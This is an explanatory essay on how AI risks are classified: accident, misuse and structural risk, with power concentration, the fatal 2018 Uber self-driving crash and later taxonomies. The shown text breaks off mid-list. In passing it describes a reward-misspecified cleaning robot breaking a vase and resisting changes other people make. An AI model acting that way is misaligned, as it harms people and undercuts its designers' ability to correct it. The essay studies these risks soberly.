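# Accident, misuse and structural risk from AI, and where concentrated power fits

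## The basic terms and the division before 2019

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) usually sort them by cause. In the late 2010s they commonly used two categories, accident and misuse. Accident risk is the risk of harm from an AI system behaving in ways its makers or users did not intend. Misuse risk is the risk of harm from people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this division obscures another source of harm, the incentives and competitive pressures under which people build and use AI. They called such conditions "structure", a term borrowed from the social sciences.

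A third category has since become common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, which arise from AI's wide deployment across society and the economy. Concentrated power is hard to fit into any of these schemes. A company can come to dominate a market, or a government its citizens, while every AI system involved works as intended, and it may be hard to identify when anyone misused one.

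### Accidents and misuse

Much of the early vocabulary comes from two documents. The earlier one, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result when people design an AI system badly. Its running example is an imaginary cleaning robot. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock the vase over because its reward includes no penalty for doing so. The broken vase is an accident because nobody wanted it broken or tampered with the robot. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the room also has walls and electrical sockets, and no one can list every possible disruption in advance. Penalizing the robot whenever the room differs from its starting state also fails, because the robot will then resist changes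 that other people make.

Amodei and colleagues sorted such failures by where the design went wrong. In the vase example, the designer wrote down the wrong objective function (the score that the system learns to maximise). In other cases, the designer knows the right objective, but checking it often is impractical. A robot should throw out a stray candy wrapper and keep a stray phone, but it cannot ask the staff about every object. In a third group, the objective is right but the system has had too little training, so a robot trained in an office does something dangerous on a factory floor. Amodei and colleagues deliberately framed all of these as engineering problems, because they thought that discussion of accidents had focused too much on extreme scenarios about superintelligent machines. They left deliberate harm to other researchers. A list of related topics near the end of the paper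 includes "abuse", meaning the use of learning systems to attack or harm people, along with privacy, fairness and policy.

Two years later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) covered that entry at length. It drew on a 2017 workshop in Oxford and looked at threats to digital, physical and political security over roughly the next five years. One of its scenarios also involves a cleaning robot. An attacker hides a bomb in a robot of the same make as those that clean a finance ministry, and it follows the ministry's own robots in from the car park. It sweeps corridors and picks up litter until it recognises the minister, then approaches and explodes. Misuse differs from accident in that somebody intends the harm, as the attacker does here and nobody does in the case of the vase.

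Neither document offered the pair as a full list of AI's dangers. Brundage and colleagues stated that they considered only cases in which a person or organisation sets out to undermine the security of another. That excluded indirect effects such as mass unemployment, as well as threats from the interaction of actors who mean no harm, such as competing groups that cut back on safety to get ahead of one another. They called such threats "real, important, and urgent" and said they needed further study. The report, which had Dafoe among its 26 authors, thus identified the gap a year before the 2019 article set out to fill it.

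Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse had nonetheless become a prevailing approach by the time of their article. Their own definitions are fairly broad, and they count any unethical use of AI as misuse, with malicious use as only the clearest case. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) describes accidents as unintended harms that the developers could in principle have foreseen or prevented. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which took up the idea of structural risk within months of the article, uses narrower definitions. It restricts accidents to technical ones and misuse to the direct misapplication of a system.

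These differences affect how cases are classified. For example, a company might knowingly ship an unsafe product because a rival is about to ship one. This is arguably misuse if the term covers all unethical conduct involving AI, but if it covers only direct misapplication, the case falls into whatever category remains after accidents and misuse are excluded. Anyone who wants to say how much risk is structural therefore has to decide first how broadly to define accidents and misuse, and people who use these terms often don't.

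### Structure and agency

Social scientists have long argued over how much of people's conduct comes from their own choices and how much from their circumstances. Agency is the capacity of a person or organisation to choose and act, and so to be answerable for the result. Structure is the set of incentives, institutions and competitive conditions in which they act.

Suppose many parents drive their children to a school on a busy road because the traffic makes walking dangerous, and much of that traffic comes from the parents themselves. Each parent has agency, since any of them could walk instead, and one who speeds past the gate is responsible for that. But if only one family stops driving, the road stays about as dangerous and their own child is more exposed to the danger. The structure consists of the missing crossing, the width of the road, the time lessons start and the habits of all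 the other parents. If the town closes the street to cars for half an hour each morning, both careful and careless drivers will behave differently.

The structure in this example still depends on what people do, since somebody laid out the road and somebody could close it. When a car hits a child, an investigator can describe the collision in terms of agency (the driver was looking at a phone) and in terms of structure (two hundred cars were trying to stop in the same fifty metres), and both descriptions can be true. In this sense, structure is a perspective from which to examine any risk, by asking how incentives and surroundings raise or lower it. Treating "structural risks" as a separate class alongside accidents and misuse goes further and is disputed.

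People in AI policy have also used "structural" more loosely. *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (Dafoe, 2019), a set of slides published in June 2019, lists eight "structural sources of risk" beside accidents and misuse. Two of the eight, competitive incentives and unclear responsibility, are structural in the ordinary social-scientific sense. But the list also includes "highly technical" and "fast moving, dynamic problem", which describe the technology more than anybody's circumstances, and the same eight items appear earlier in the slides as general properties that make AI hard to govern. At that point "structural" came close to meaning whatever makes the problem difficult apart from misuse and accidents.

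### Power, and three ways of concentrating it

Power concentration means that a few people, firms or states come to hold a large share of economic, political or military power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines it more narrowly, as AI capabilities coming under the control of fewer actors. The wider definition is more useful here because power over people can become concentrated even when control over AI is spread out. For example, a secret police force can increase its control over a population with software that any of a dozen competing companies would sell it.

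Three forms of concentrated power need separating because they come about differently. One is market dominance, in which one or a few companies make most of the sales in a market and can set terms for customers, suppliers and would-be rivals. This can happen without anyone planning it, simply because firms want to do well in business. If large firms gain more from AI than small ones do, they will take a larger share of their markets. Dafoe's slides list "natural global oligopolies", markets with only a few sellers worldwide, among the near-term political challenges from AI, and the word "natural" suggests that these can form without a conspiracy.

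A government's hold over its people consists in its capacity to watch, steer and punish them, and AI can make all of that cheaper. The early documents already treat this differently. Brundage and colleagues count surveillance and repression as malicious use. They judge harm from the victim's point of view, so the label applies even if the officials in charge regard their work as ordinary policing. Dafoe's 2020 essay instead lists the falling cost of surveillance and repression, alongside inequality and oligopoly, among the ways even mundane AI could shift the basic conditions of social and political life.

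A seizure of power is a deliberate act by which a person or group takes control without a legitimate claim to it. The standard example is a military coup, which has a plan, a date, and people who can be put on trial if it fails. Market dominance usually has none of these, and a government's control may grow over decades under officials who each inherit most of it from their predecessors.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains that Roman republican writers already distinguished *dominium*, domination by private parties, from *imperium*, domination by the state. A seizure of power could fall under either, because it is defined by how the power was obtained. There is also a case for treating all three forms together. Dafoe's handbook chapter *AI Governance* (2022) groups corporate malfeasance, military coups and unaccountable political systems as failures to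 solve the perennial problem of keeping powerful bodies under control. This fairly describes what they have in common, but it does not help much with classifying them by cause, because they differ in who intended what, and the distinction between accident and misuse depends on intent.

Having power is also different from abusing it. Political philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party) have long studied this difference, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives their two stock examples. In one, a well-meaning slaveholder mostly leaves the slaves alone, though the law would permit any cruelty. In the other, an empire rules a colony whose inhabitants have no political rights, but for its own reasons it hardly governs them. Republicans object in both cases that one party could interfere at will, whether or not it ever does. Joseph Priestley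 made this point about the American colonies in 1769, when he argued that a parliament able to compel the colonists to pay one penny could also compel them to pay their last. Republicans think it is absurd to define freedom as merely the absence of interference, because these slaves and colonists would then have a good deal of it, and a slave could become freer by learning to humour the slaveholder.

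Critics reply that this is just a roundabout way of saying that people want to be secure against interference. Philip Pettit, the philosopher most responsible for reviving the republican view, answers that an exceptionally kind slaveholder also provides that security while remaining a slaveholder. The distinction is useful whichever side one takes, and it does not imply that all great power is objectionable. Republicans can accept a central bank's wide discretion over a whole economy, for example, as long as the bank must answer for how it uses that discretion, judged against publicly known goals. How large a share of power someone holds is therefore a separate question from whether anything reliably checks them.

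The difference directly affects how AI risks are sorted. A ruler who uses face recognition to hunt down opponents is misusing AI by almost any definition. If a ruler or company has only acquired the ability to do such things, they have not yet abused it, and no machine has malfunctioned. But other people now depend on their restraint, and neither "accident" nor "misuse" is an obvious name for that.

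### The article and its setting

Dafoe and Zwetsloot came to AI from the study of politics and war. When their article appeared, Dafoe was an associate professor at Oxford and directed the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the university's Future of Humanity Institute. He had previously studied the peace between liberal states, honour and reputation as motives for war, and technology's role in history. Zwetsloot was finishing a doctorate in political science at Yale, held a research fellowship at Georgetown and was an affiliate of the Oxford center. Dafoe has since become director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The article was published on February 11, 2019 in *Lawfare*, an American outlet on law and national security, so its first readers were more likely to work in policy than in machine learning research.

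Those readers had reason to care how the risks were divided. Governments had adopted nearly 20 national AI plans, announced billions of dollars in funding and held dozens of hearings. In the previous couple of months, Canada and France had launched an international panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change, the US Congress had created a national security commission on AI, and the Pentagon had asked an advisory body to draw up ethical principles. Many of these initiatives had a mandate to reduce risk. If their staff knew only about accidents and misuse, they would tend to fund only better engineering and tighter restrictions on bad actors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe worried that policymakers would then define both the problems and the solutions too narrowly.

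The article proposes that analysts "complement" their focus on misuse and accidents with a structural perspective. The word "complement" appears twice in the article, and GovAI's own listing of the piece, *Thinking About Risks From AI*, uses the sentence in its summary. The article never ranks structure above the other two as a cause of harm. The closest it comes is a remark toward the end that "many of the risks from AI have structural causes", which does not claim that most do. Dafoe's 2020 essay likewise holds that good governance of AI needs the lenses of misuse and accident as well as structure. At least some later work also presents structural risk as a complement to the older pair, including *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022).

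Others have made the stronger claim that structure accounts for most of the danger. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, wrote that the large majority of existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe) is structural, "like climate change". Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, reports that the structural framing has led some researchers to hold that most AI risks are inherently structural, and cites Krueger and a 2022 post by Sam Clarke. The citation of Krueger is accurate, but the citation of Clarke is not, because Clarke and Whittlestone argue in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that if structure is a perspective that can be applied to any risk, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of the risk is structural.

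The two claims also need different support. A structural perspective is worth adding if there are some serious harms that the accident and misuse perspectives miss or explain badly. Showing that most of the risk is structural would require a way to decide which risks count as structural and some estimate of how large each one is, and the 2019 article contains neither.

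## The 2019 argument, step by step

Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not number their premises, but their argument divides fairly naturally into four steps:

1. People who think of AI risk as accident or misuse tend to examine only the last step in the chain of causes, meaning the person who abused the technology or the system that malfunctioned.
2. Technology can make harm more likely by changing people's incentives, even when it works as intended and nobody abuses it.
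3. In many situations, changing one actor's behaviour would leave the level of risk about the same.
4. Policymakers therefore need a third way of looking at risk, which examines incentives and surroundings directly.

Someone who sees only the last step before a harm will recommend ethical guidelines for engineers and users, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for whoever was at fault. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that the chain of causes is often much longer, and that policymakers who look only at its end miss many chances to intervene.

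The 2019 paper uses the First World War to show how technology can do harm without malfunction or abuse. According to a prominent interpretation, Europe's railways helped to cause the war and to widen it. The timetables for moving an army by rail interlocked, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Even a government that only wanted to defend itself had reason to mobilise early, since its neighbour might do so first. On this account, the railways worked as intended and carrying soldiers was an ordinary use of them, so a search for malfunction or abuse would miss their part in the war.

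The article then lists questions to ask about a new technology. Does it make defensive moves hard to tell from offensive ones? Does it create capabilities that spread easily and can be used for both good and bad ends? Does it add to uncertainty and misunderstanding? Does it let someone gain privately while harming the public, or improve performance by reducing safety? Does it make a competition seem winner-take-all? For the railway timetables, the answer to the first question would be yes, because mobilising to resist an invasion looks much the same from across the border as mobilising to launch one.

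### The one-agent test

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structure from agency by what policymakers would try to change under each perspective. Policymakers worried about misuse would try to change a malicious person's motives or keep the technology away from that person, while those worried about accidents would want a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. Both approaches assume that one agent could make the harm much less likely by behaving differently. People who take the structural perspective assume that this is false in many situations. A risk therefore counts as structural if changing a single actor's behaviour would not much reduce it. This can be called the one-agent test, though the article does not use that name.

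The article uses the analogy of an avalanche. A skier may set one off, but if the slope is steep and heavy with snow, the next skier or a warm afternoon could have done the same. It may therefore be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than who was on it. Clarke and Whittlestone add that when many people could start the slide, preventing it person by person means stopping all of them.

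Suppose ten developers are building powerful AI systems, and each independently has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89.3%. If one developer leaves the field or becomes perfectly safe, the chance falls only to 86.6%. But suppose each developer's risk comes mostly from pressure to release quickly, and easing that pressure cuts each one's risk to 5%. The chance of at least one disaster then falls to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40.1%. Getting it that low by removing developers would require removing eight of the ten.

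This comparison is a little unfair, since it sets a change in one developer against a change in all ten. It works only because the ten developers' risks share a cause. If one had bad engineers, another a reckless founder and a third a faulty data centre, no single measure would bring every developer's risk down to 5%. The calculation also leaves out how developers react to one another. If the others hire the departing developer's staff and take over its customers, the risk might not fall even to 86.6%. But if its departure eases competition, the risk might fall further. A drop of 2.7 percentage points is still well worth having if the disaster is large enough, so "about the same" has to mean that the drop is small relative to the total risk. The numbers don't show how much of the actual risk from AI is structural.

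Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a similar-sounding definition of structural risks, describing them as harms from the interaction of many agents "where no single agent is at fault". But an agent can be at fault and still have little influence on the outcome. In the example above, all ten developers might be reckless and fully at fault, and reforming any one of them would still barely change the total.

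Dafoe has since described competitive pressure more exactly, as the slope of a curve showing how a competitor's probability of winning changes with its investment in winning, while its rival's investment stays fixed. The curve is flat if the outcome is a lottery, because effort makes no difference, or if the competitor is so far ahead or behind that more effort won't matter. It can be steep when the two are nearly even. Suppose the probability of winning, p, follows the S-shaped logistic curve that statisticians often use for contests. The slope is then proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 in an even race and 0.0475 when one side has a 95% chance of winning. The same small increase in effort therefore raises the probability of winning about five times as much in the even race.

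As the curve steepens, some competitors drop out, and those who remain put more into winning and less into other things they value. Whatever raises one side's chance of winning lowers the other's, so they put more into winning than would be best for them jointly. Competition often rewards safety, since parents pay extra for safe cars. Dafoe answers this objection by limiting the worry to the part of safety that doesn't help anyone win. Pedestrian safety is partly of this kind, because the pedestrian isn't the one buying the car.

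*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts about a list of risks. On average, they judged the likelihood of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics to be 16.6%. The survey described these dynamics as a race that makes developers or states more likely to release unsafe systems. The figure can't simply be added to those for other risks on the list, because a race could contribute to several of them.

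### How AI could change the structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that AI can alter the conditions in which people make decisions, and that existing conditions can alter how people build and use AI. Some later work includes only the first effect. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, for example, uses "structural risks" for the broader impact of AI on society and its institutions.

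The article's main example of AI changing the structure is nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state deters attack by keeping a second-strike capability, which means that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike for it to retaliate. Submarines and mobile missiles serve this purpose because they are hard to find. AI, together with other new technologies, might help a rival collect and process enough data to track these weapons and the command systems that control them. A government that feared losing its weapons in a first strike would then have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it did not want war. AI could therefore make a war more likely even if the war involved no AI at all, either in autonomous weapons or in a faulty warning system.

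Cyber operations could work similarly. States already have reason to break into one another's networks before any conflict, and a government that discovers an intruder can't easily tell whether the intruder is watching for an attack or preparing one. Scholars call this the cybersecurity dilemma. Many analysts worried in 2019 that AI would help attackers more than defenders, which would give states more reason to break in first and to escalate quickly in a crisis. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also mention lost jobs, eroded privacy and monopolistic markets as possible results of the same kind of process.

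They write that it "remains to be seen" how plausible the nuclear scenario is. They accept that somebody could cause a crisis or erode privacy on purpose, but argue that both can happen without anyone intending them. Clarke and Whittlestone call such cases "non-AI" risks partly caused by AI. The name is clumsy but useful, because someone who looked only for misbehaving AI systems would miss these risks.

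### The Uber crash

The article illustrates influence in the other direction with a real crash. On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. (The post by Clarke and Whittlestone wrongly says that the crash killed a passenger.) An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat to take over if anything went wrong.

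Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe reply that the car detected Herzberg early enough to brake, but engineers had deliberately turned off the emergency brake. They write that the engineers feared oversensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

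Much of this matches a late 2018 Business Insider investigation based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. In November 2017, a product team asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a planned demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve sharply on its own. They said this was for safety, because an abrupt manoeuvre could cause a crash if nearby drivers were not paying attention. One employee pointed out that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. The timing suggests the demonstration may have influenced the decision, but the engineers' stated reason had nothing to do with competitors or the chief executive.

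Nine months after the article appeared, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, completed its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report describes how the vision system also failed. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then alternated between the two before briefly classifying her as a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using its record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. It also made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

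The software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the hardest braking its designers allowed could no longer prevent the collision. They had programmed it to wait one more second so that a false alarm could clear or the operator could take over. After that, it was supposed to brake hard only if that would avoid a crash altogether. Since it would not, the system sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

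Uber had also disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. According to both companies, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, assuming ideal sensors. The simulated car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and worked out with Volvo which commands should take priority. Uber had therefore been testing on public roads without fixing a conflict that could be fixed.

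So the article dismissed the technical explanation too quickly, and the NTSB's explanation of the braking design does not mention rival companies. But the NTSB's report gives other reasons to look beyond the technology. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. In the autumn of 2017, the unit cut the number of operators per car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Supervisors had video of the operators but rarely watched it. Federal regulators invited developers to submit safety assessments but did not require them, and Arizona required very little of anyone who tested with a person in the car.

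The claim about competition also looks weaker in light of Dafoe's curve. According to another Business Insider article, Uber's cars had trouble averaging 13 miles between interventions by the human driver, while Waymo reported more than 5,500 miles and General Motors more than 1,200. A company that far behind has little to gain from slightly more effort. The close contest was inside Uber, over whether the unit would survive, and one good demonstration ride might have decided it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention both career and market pressures, but there is better evidence for the career pressures.

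The one-agent test gives different results for this crash and for Uber's test fleet as a whole. Vasquez spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. One person's behaviour could therefore have saved Herzberg's life, so by this test her death was not structural. But replacing that one operator would have left most of the fleet's risk in place. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year, although it seldom checked, and the NTSB notes that people are consistently very poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails. The article's claim was about levels of risk, so the fleet is the fairer case to test it on.

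In March 2019 Polk (2019), the attorney for Yavapai County, Arizona, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" over the death. Her office had taken the case because the local prosecutors had worked with Uber before. Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide (ABC15, *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*). She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, 2023). People still dispute whether this divided the blame fairly.

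### Autonomous weapons

Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that legislatures, agencies and courts can ease such pressures within a country by setting rules that bind every competitor. The main obstacle is usually that regulators lack money and expertise. The problem is harder between countries because no authority governs them all.

Their example is a remark by Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, about weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. Work knew such systems could fail badly. He thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did and it was at a disadvantage because they were "operating at machine speed". Scharre (2018), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War*, quotes a blunter version from May 2016, in which Work asked how the country should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make decisions faster, even if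 the decisions are bad.

Better engineering would make these weapons less likely to fail, but Work's reason for adopting them would remain as long as they were faster. His position is also conditional, since he would adopt them only in response to another government. If every government took that position, none would build them first, and the restraint could last indefinitely. That restraint breaks down when governments can't see what the others are doing and start to prepare for the worst, so their ability to check on rivals is about as important as their intentions.

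### How well the premises hold up

The railway example is historically shaky. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians and political scientists still debate how much the railways mattered. If the governments of 1914 went to war for reasons that had little to do with timetables, the railways affected the pace of events more than their direction. The argument requires only that a technology could do harm in this way. Clarke and Whittlestone offer a less disputed example, fossil fuels, which harm the climate even when power stations work as designed. But that harm comes from a physical by-product, whereas the article is mainly about technology that changes what it is sensible for people to do. For AI in particular, the article gives plausible mechanisms but no documented case comparable to the Uber crash.

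The complaint about the last step in the causal chain applies more to the AI debate of the time than to safety research, because accident investigators had been examining earlier causes for decades. The NTSB report uses a standard definition of safety culture, written in 1993 by a British committee on nuclear installations, and a four-part model of safety management from aviation. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, objected to the word "accident", saying the crash was predictable and avoidable.

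Even so, the NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green finds this inexplicable, since the same report explains why an operator who has watched the car complete the route dozens of times will stop paying attention. Even investigators trained to look beyond the last step before an accident are evidently strongly inclined to blame it.

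The third premise depends on how evenly the risk is spread. If one of the ten developers has a 60% chance of causing a disaster and the other nine have a 1% chance each, the chance of at least one disaster is 63.5%. Removing the reckless developer cuts it to 8.6%, so identifying the developer most likely to cause a disaster would work very well in this case. Individuals can also matter inside a dangerous structure. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. Zwetsloot and Dafoe allowed for such cases by writing "in many situations", but they gave no method for identifying the situations their claim covers.

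A single actor can sometimes also change the structure. The NTSB recommended that the federal highway safety agency require everyone testing self-driving cars to submit a safety assessment, and that the agency evaluate each one. Only 16 developers had submitted one voluntarily, while 62 held testing permits in California alone. The agency's decision would have changed the conditions for all of them. The one-agent test therefore works best for actors of the same kind, such as rival developers, and can mislead when one of the agents writes the rules.

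### The two recommendations

Zwetsloot and Dafoe drew two practical conclusions. One was that people from more fields should work on AI policy. Those worried about misuse were learning from experts in other fields with dangerous knowledge, such as biotechnology, and those worried about accidents were turning to machine learning researchers and engineers. Many initiatives also included ethicists. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to join them, because many of them study how wars, segregation or climate change can happen without anyone wanting them. With some exceptions, especially in economics, social scientists had been slow to take an interest. Those who joined would also need technical colleagues, since nobody can judge whether AI threatens submarines without knowing what the sensors and software can do.

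The other recommendation was to spend more time on shared norms and institutions. Many projects to make AI beneficial were working within one company or one country. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this appropriate for a problem such as accidental bias in an algorithm, which a company can fix in its own product. That approach does not work when restraint by one party gives another an advantage. In the example of the ten developers, none can bring the total down to 40.1% alone, because none controls the pressure on the other nine, so all ten have to change their behaviour together.

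Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that this is difficult. The parties need a common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the lines, technical means of checking compliance, and enough political will to punish violations. Even then they may fail. But rivals have succeeded before, at least for a while, as the article's two examples show. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each could remain confident of its ability to strike back. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is still in force.

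## Whether structural risk is a separate kind of risk

Readers of the 2019 article have understood structural risk in two ways. Some treat structure as a perspective on any risk, including accidents and misuse. Others treat structural risk as a separate category of harms that are neither accidents nor misuse. It only makes sense to ask how much of the danger from AI is structural, and whether that part deserves more money than the rest, if structural risk is a category.

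The article's wording supports reading structural risk as either a separate category or a perspective. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that "other kinds of risk" do not fit neatly into the division between misuse and accidents, which suggests a category is missing, but in the next sentence they recommend a structural perspective.

### Structure as a perspective

Clarke and Whittlestone argue for treating structure as a perspective on risk rather than a separate kind of risk. They had found the boundaries of structural risk confusing, especially when competition leads a developer to skimp on safety. The resulting failure is an accident under the usual definition, but it also has a structural cause. Someone who takes their view can accept both descriptions and ask how much the incentives raised the chance of failure.

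This is also why Clarke and Whittlestone think it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous system this year. Easing the pressure to release quickly would cut that to 4%. Better testing, with the pressure unchanged, would cut it to 5%. The pressure then accounts for 60% of the risk and the poor testing for 50%, a total of 110%. The total exceeds 100% because some of the possible disasters need both a rushed release and poor testing. Removing either one would prevent them, so they count toward both percentages. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they ask how many lung cancers are due to smoking and how many to asbestos.

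Clarke and Whittlestone suggest asking instead how important structural causes are for a particular risk, or how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with other measures. Both questions can be answered in the example, where easing the pressure removes six percentage points of risk and better testing removes five. In a footnote, they allow that someone could define structural risks as those in which structural causes are especially important. They add that anyone who uses this definition should say so and expect the category to have vague boundaries.

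### Structure as a category

*What we're missing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats structural risk as a separate category. It warns of unforeseen structural risks regardless of whether people design advanced AI safely or use it responsibly. On this view, structural risks are those that would remain if people prevented accidents and misuse. The three-way division is easy to teach, and some teaching material uses it. According to a commenter on Krueger's post, the 2019 article reached newcomers through the curriculum of AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course.

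Some risks, such as the threat to nuclear deterrence, clearly would remain even if AI systems were safely designed and responsibly used. But counting only those risks as structural leaves out the Uber crash, which safe design and an attentive operator would probably have prevented. The definition would then omit half of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted people to notice.

A category also needs a rule for mixed cases. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale harms from AI, sorts harms into six types using a decision tree meant to cover every case. One type is for harms where no single institution was primarily responsible for creating the technology. The other five depend on what the creators intended and whether the technology serves those intentions. This gives each harm a definite place, but it separates the first type from the other five by who made the technology, without considering the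 pressures on its makers. Uber was plainly responsible for its self-driving system, so the crash would go under one of the other five types however strong the pressure on its engineers was.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, avoids the problem by describing each risk on seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm and whether it comes from a single agent or several interacting ones. Under another dimension, linearity, "structural" describes harms that arise through feedback loops, cascades and other nonlinear causes. A risk can then be both intentional and structural, which a system of mutually exclusive categories doesn't allow.

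This scheme seems to me the tidiest, but it changes the meaning of "structural." The earlier example of ten developers is structural by the one-agent test, but it contains no feedback or cascade. Chin would presumably classify it by the number of agents instead of calling it structural.

### Clarke's two groups and Kilian's three

Clarke and Whittlestone did think that a structural perspective helps people notice two groups of risks. They called one "AI risks with structural causes". It includes the Uber crash, and cases in which researchers publish a language model to help their reputations and somebody else uses it to produce misinformation. In a third, more speculative example, companies and armies hand more and more decisions to AI systems because they can't otherwise keep up with their competitors, and people gradually lose control of the future even though nobody is malicious or incompetent.

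The other group, "non-AI risks partly caused by AI", contains harms whose immediate cause need not be AI. Easily produced misinformation might leave people so unsure what to believe that countries can't coordinate in a global crisis. AI might speed up a dangerous area of biotechnology, and someone might then use the results in an attack. The group also includes the 2019 article's examples of nuclear deterrence, eroded privacy and monopolistic markets.

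Four of the eight examples, as the post describes them, also involve somebody's malice or incompetence. The two groups therefore cut across accident and misuse, as Clarke and Whittlestone intended. They are mainly useful as a hint about where to look. An investigator would start with the people who build and deploy AI when studying the risks with structural causes, but for the non-AI risks, the people who matter may be nuclear planners or virologists outside AI.

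Clarke later lost confidence in the groups. In a comment under the post, he wrote that the grouping mostly introduced "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". His main point was now that things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often a complicated mixture of the three. One could call a risk structural if it was mostly due to incentives, but he thought it unclear what "mostly" meant. The footnote's compromise has the same problem, because "especially important" is no clearer than "mostly". The objection doesn't affect the perspective, since an analyst can ask about incentives without deciding whether they were the main cause.

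Kilian, who first posted *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* in June 2024 and revised it in May 2025, builds on Clarke's groups and adds another. The 2025 version divides structural risks by what comes first in the chain of causes:

- **Antecedent structural causes.** Social conditions make an AI hazard more likely. Developers have a strong habit of sharing their work openly, for example, which can put a dangerous model into the hands of people who remove its safeguards.
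- **Antecedent AI system causes.** An AI system changes social conditions. Kilian's main example is the software that selects what people see on social media, which many believe has made politics more polarised.
- **Deleterious feedback loops.** Each side keeps making the other worse. Companies race to release products, governments invest more because they fear falling behind, and the investment speeds up the companies' race.

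The loops are the useful addition. Kilian describes one between the United States and China. China removed barriers between civilian research and its military, which increased American distrust, and the United States restricted sales of advanced chips. A black market in chips followed, and China put more effort into making its own. This loop doesn't fit well into either of Clarke's groups, because each government's response changed the conditions the other faced.

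However, the scheme is hard to use for sorting cases. Kilian concedes that finding what came first is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", and also writes that all structural risks involve feedback loops, in which case the loops can't distinguish one group from the others. The paper gives using an AI system to design a bioweapon as an example of an antecedent AI system cause, although nearly everyone else would call it misuse. Its introduction also calls structural risks "a distinct category", while a later section says that it is clearer to frame them as a perspective.

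### Google DeepMind's four areas

The most prominent scheme to include structural risks comes from a company that builds AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Google DeepMind published in April 2025 with Dafoe among its authors, concerns AI that matches highly skilled people at most mental work. It groups risks by what a developer could do about them, and divides them into four areas:

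- **Misuse.** A user deliberately gets the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. A hacker might use it to attack critical infrastructure.
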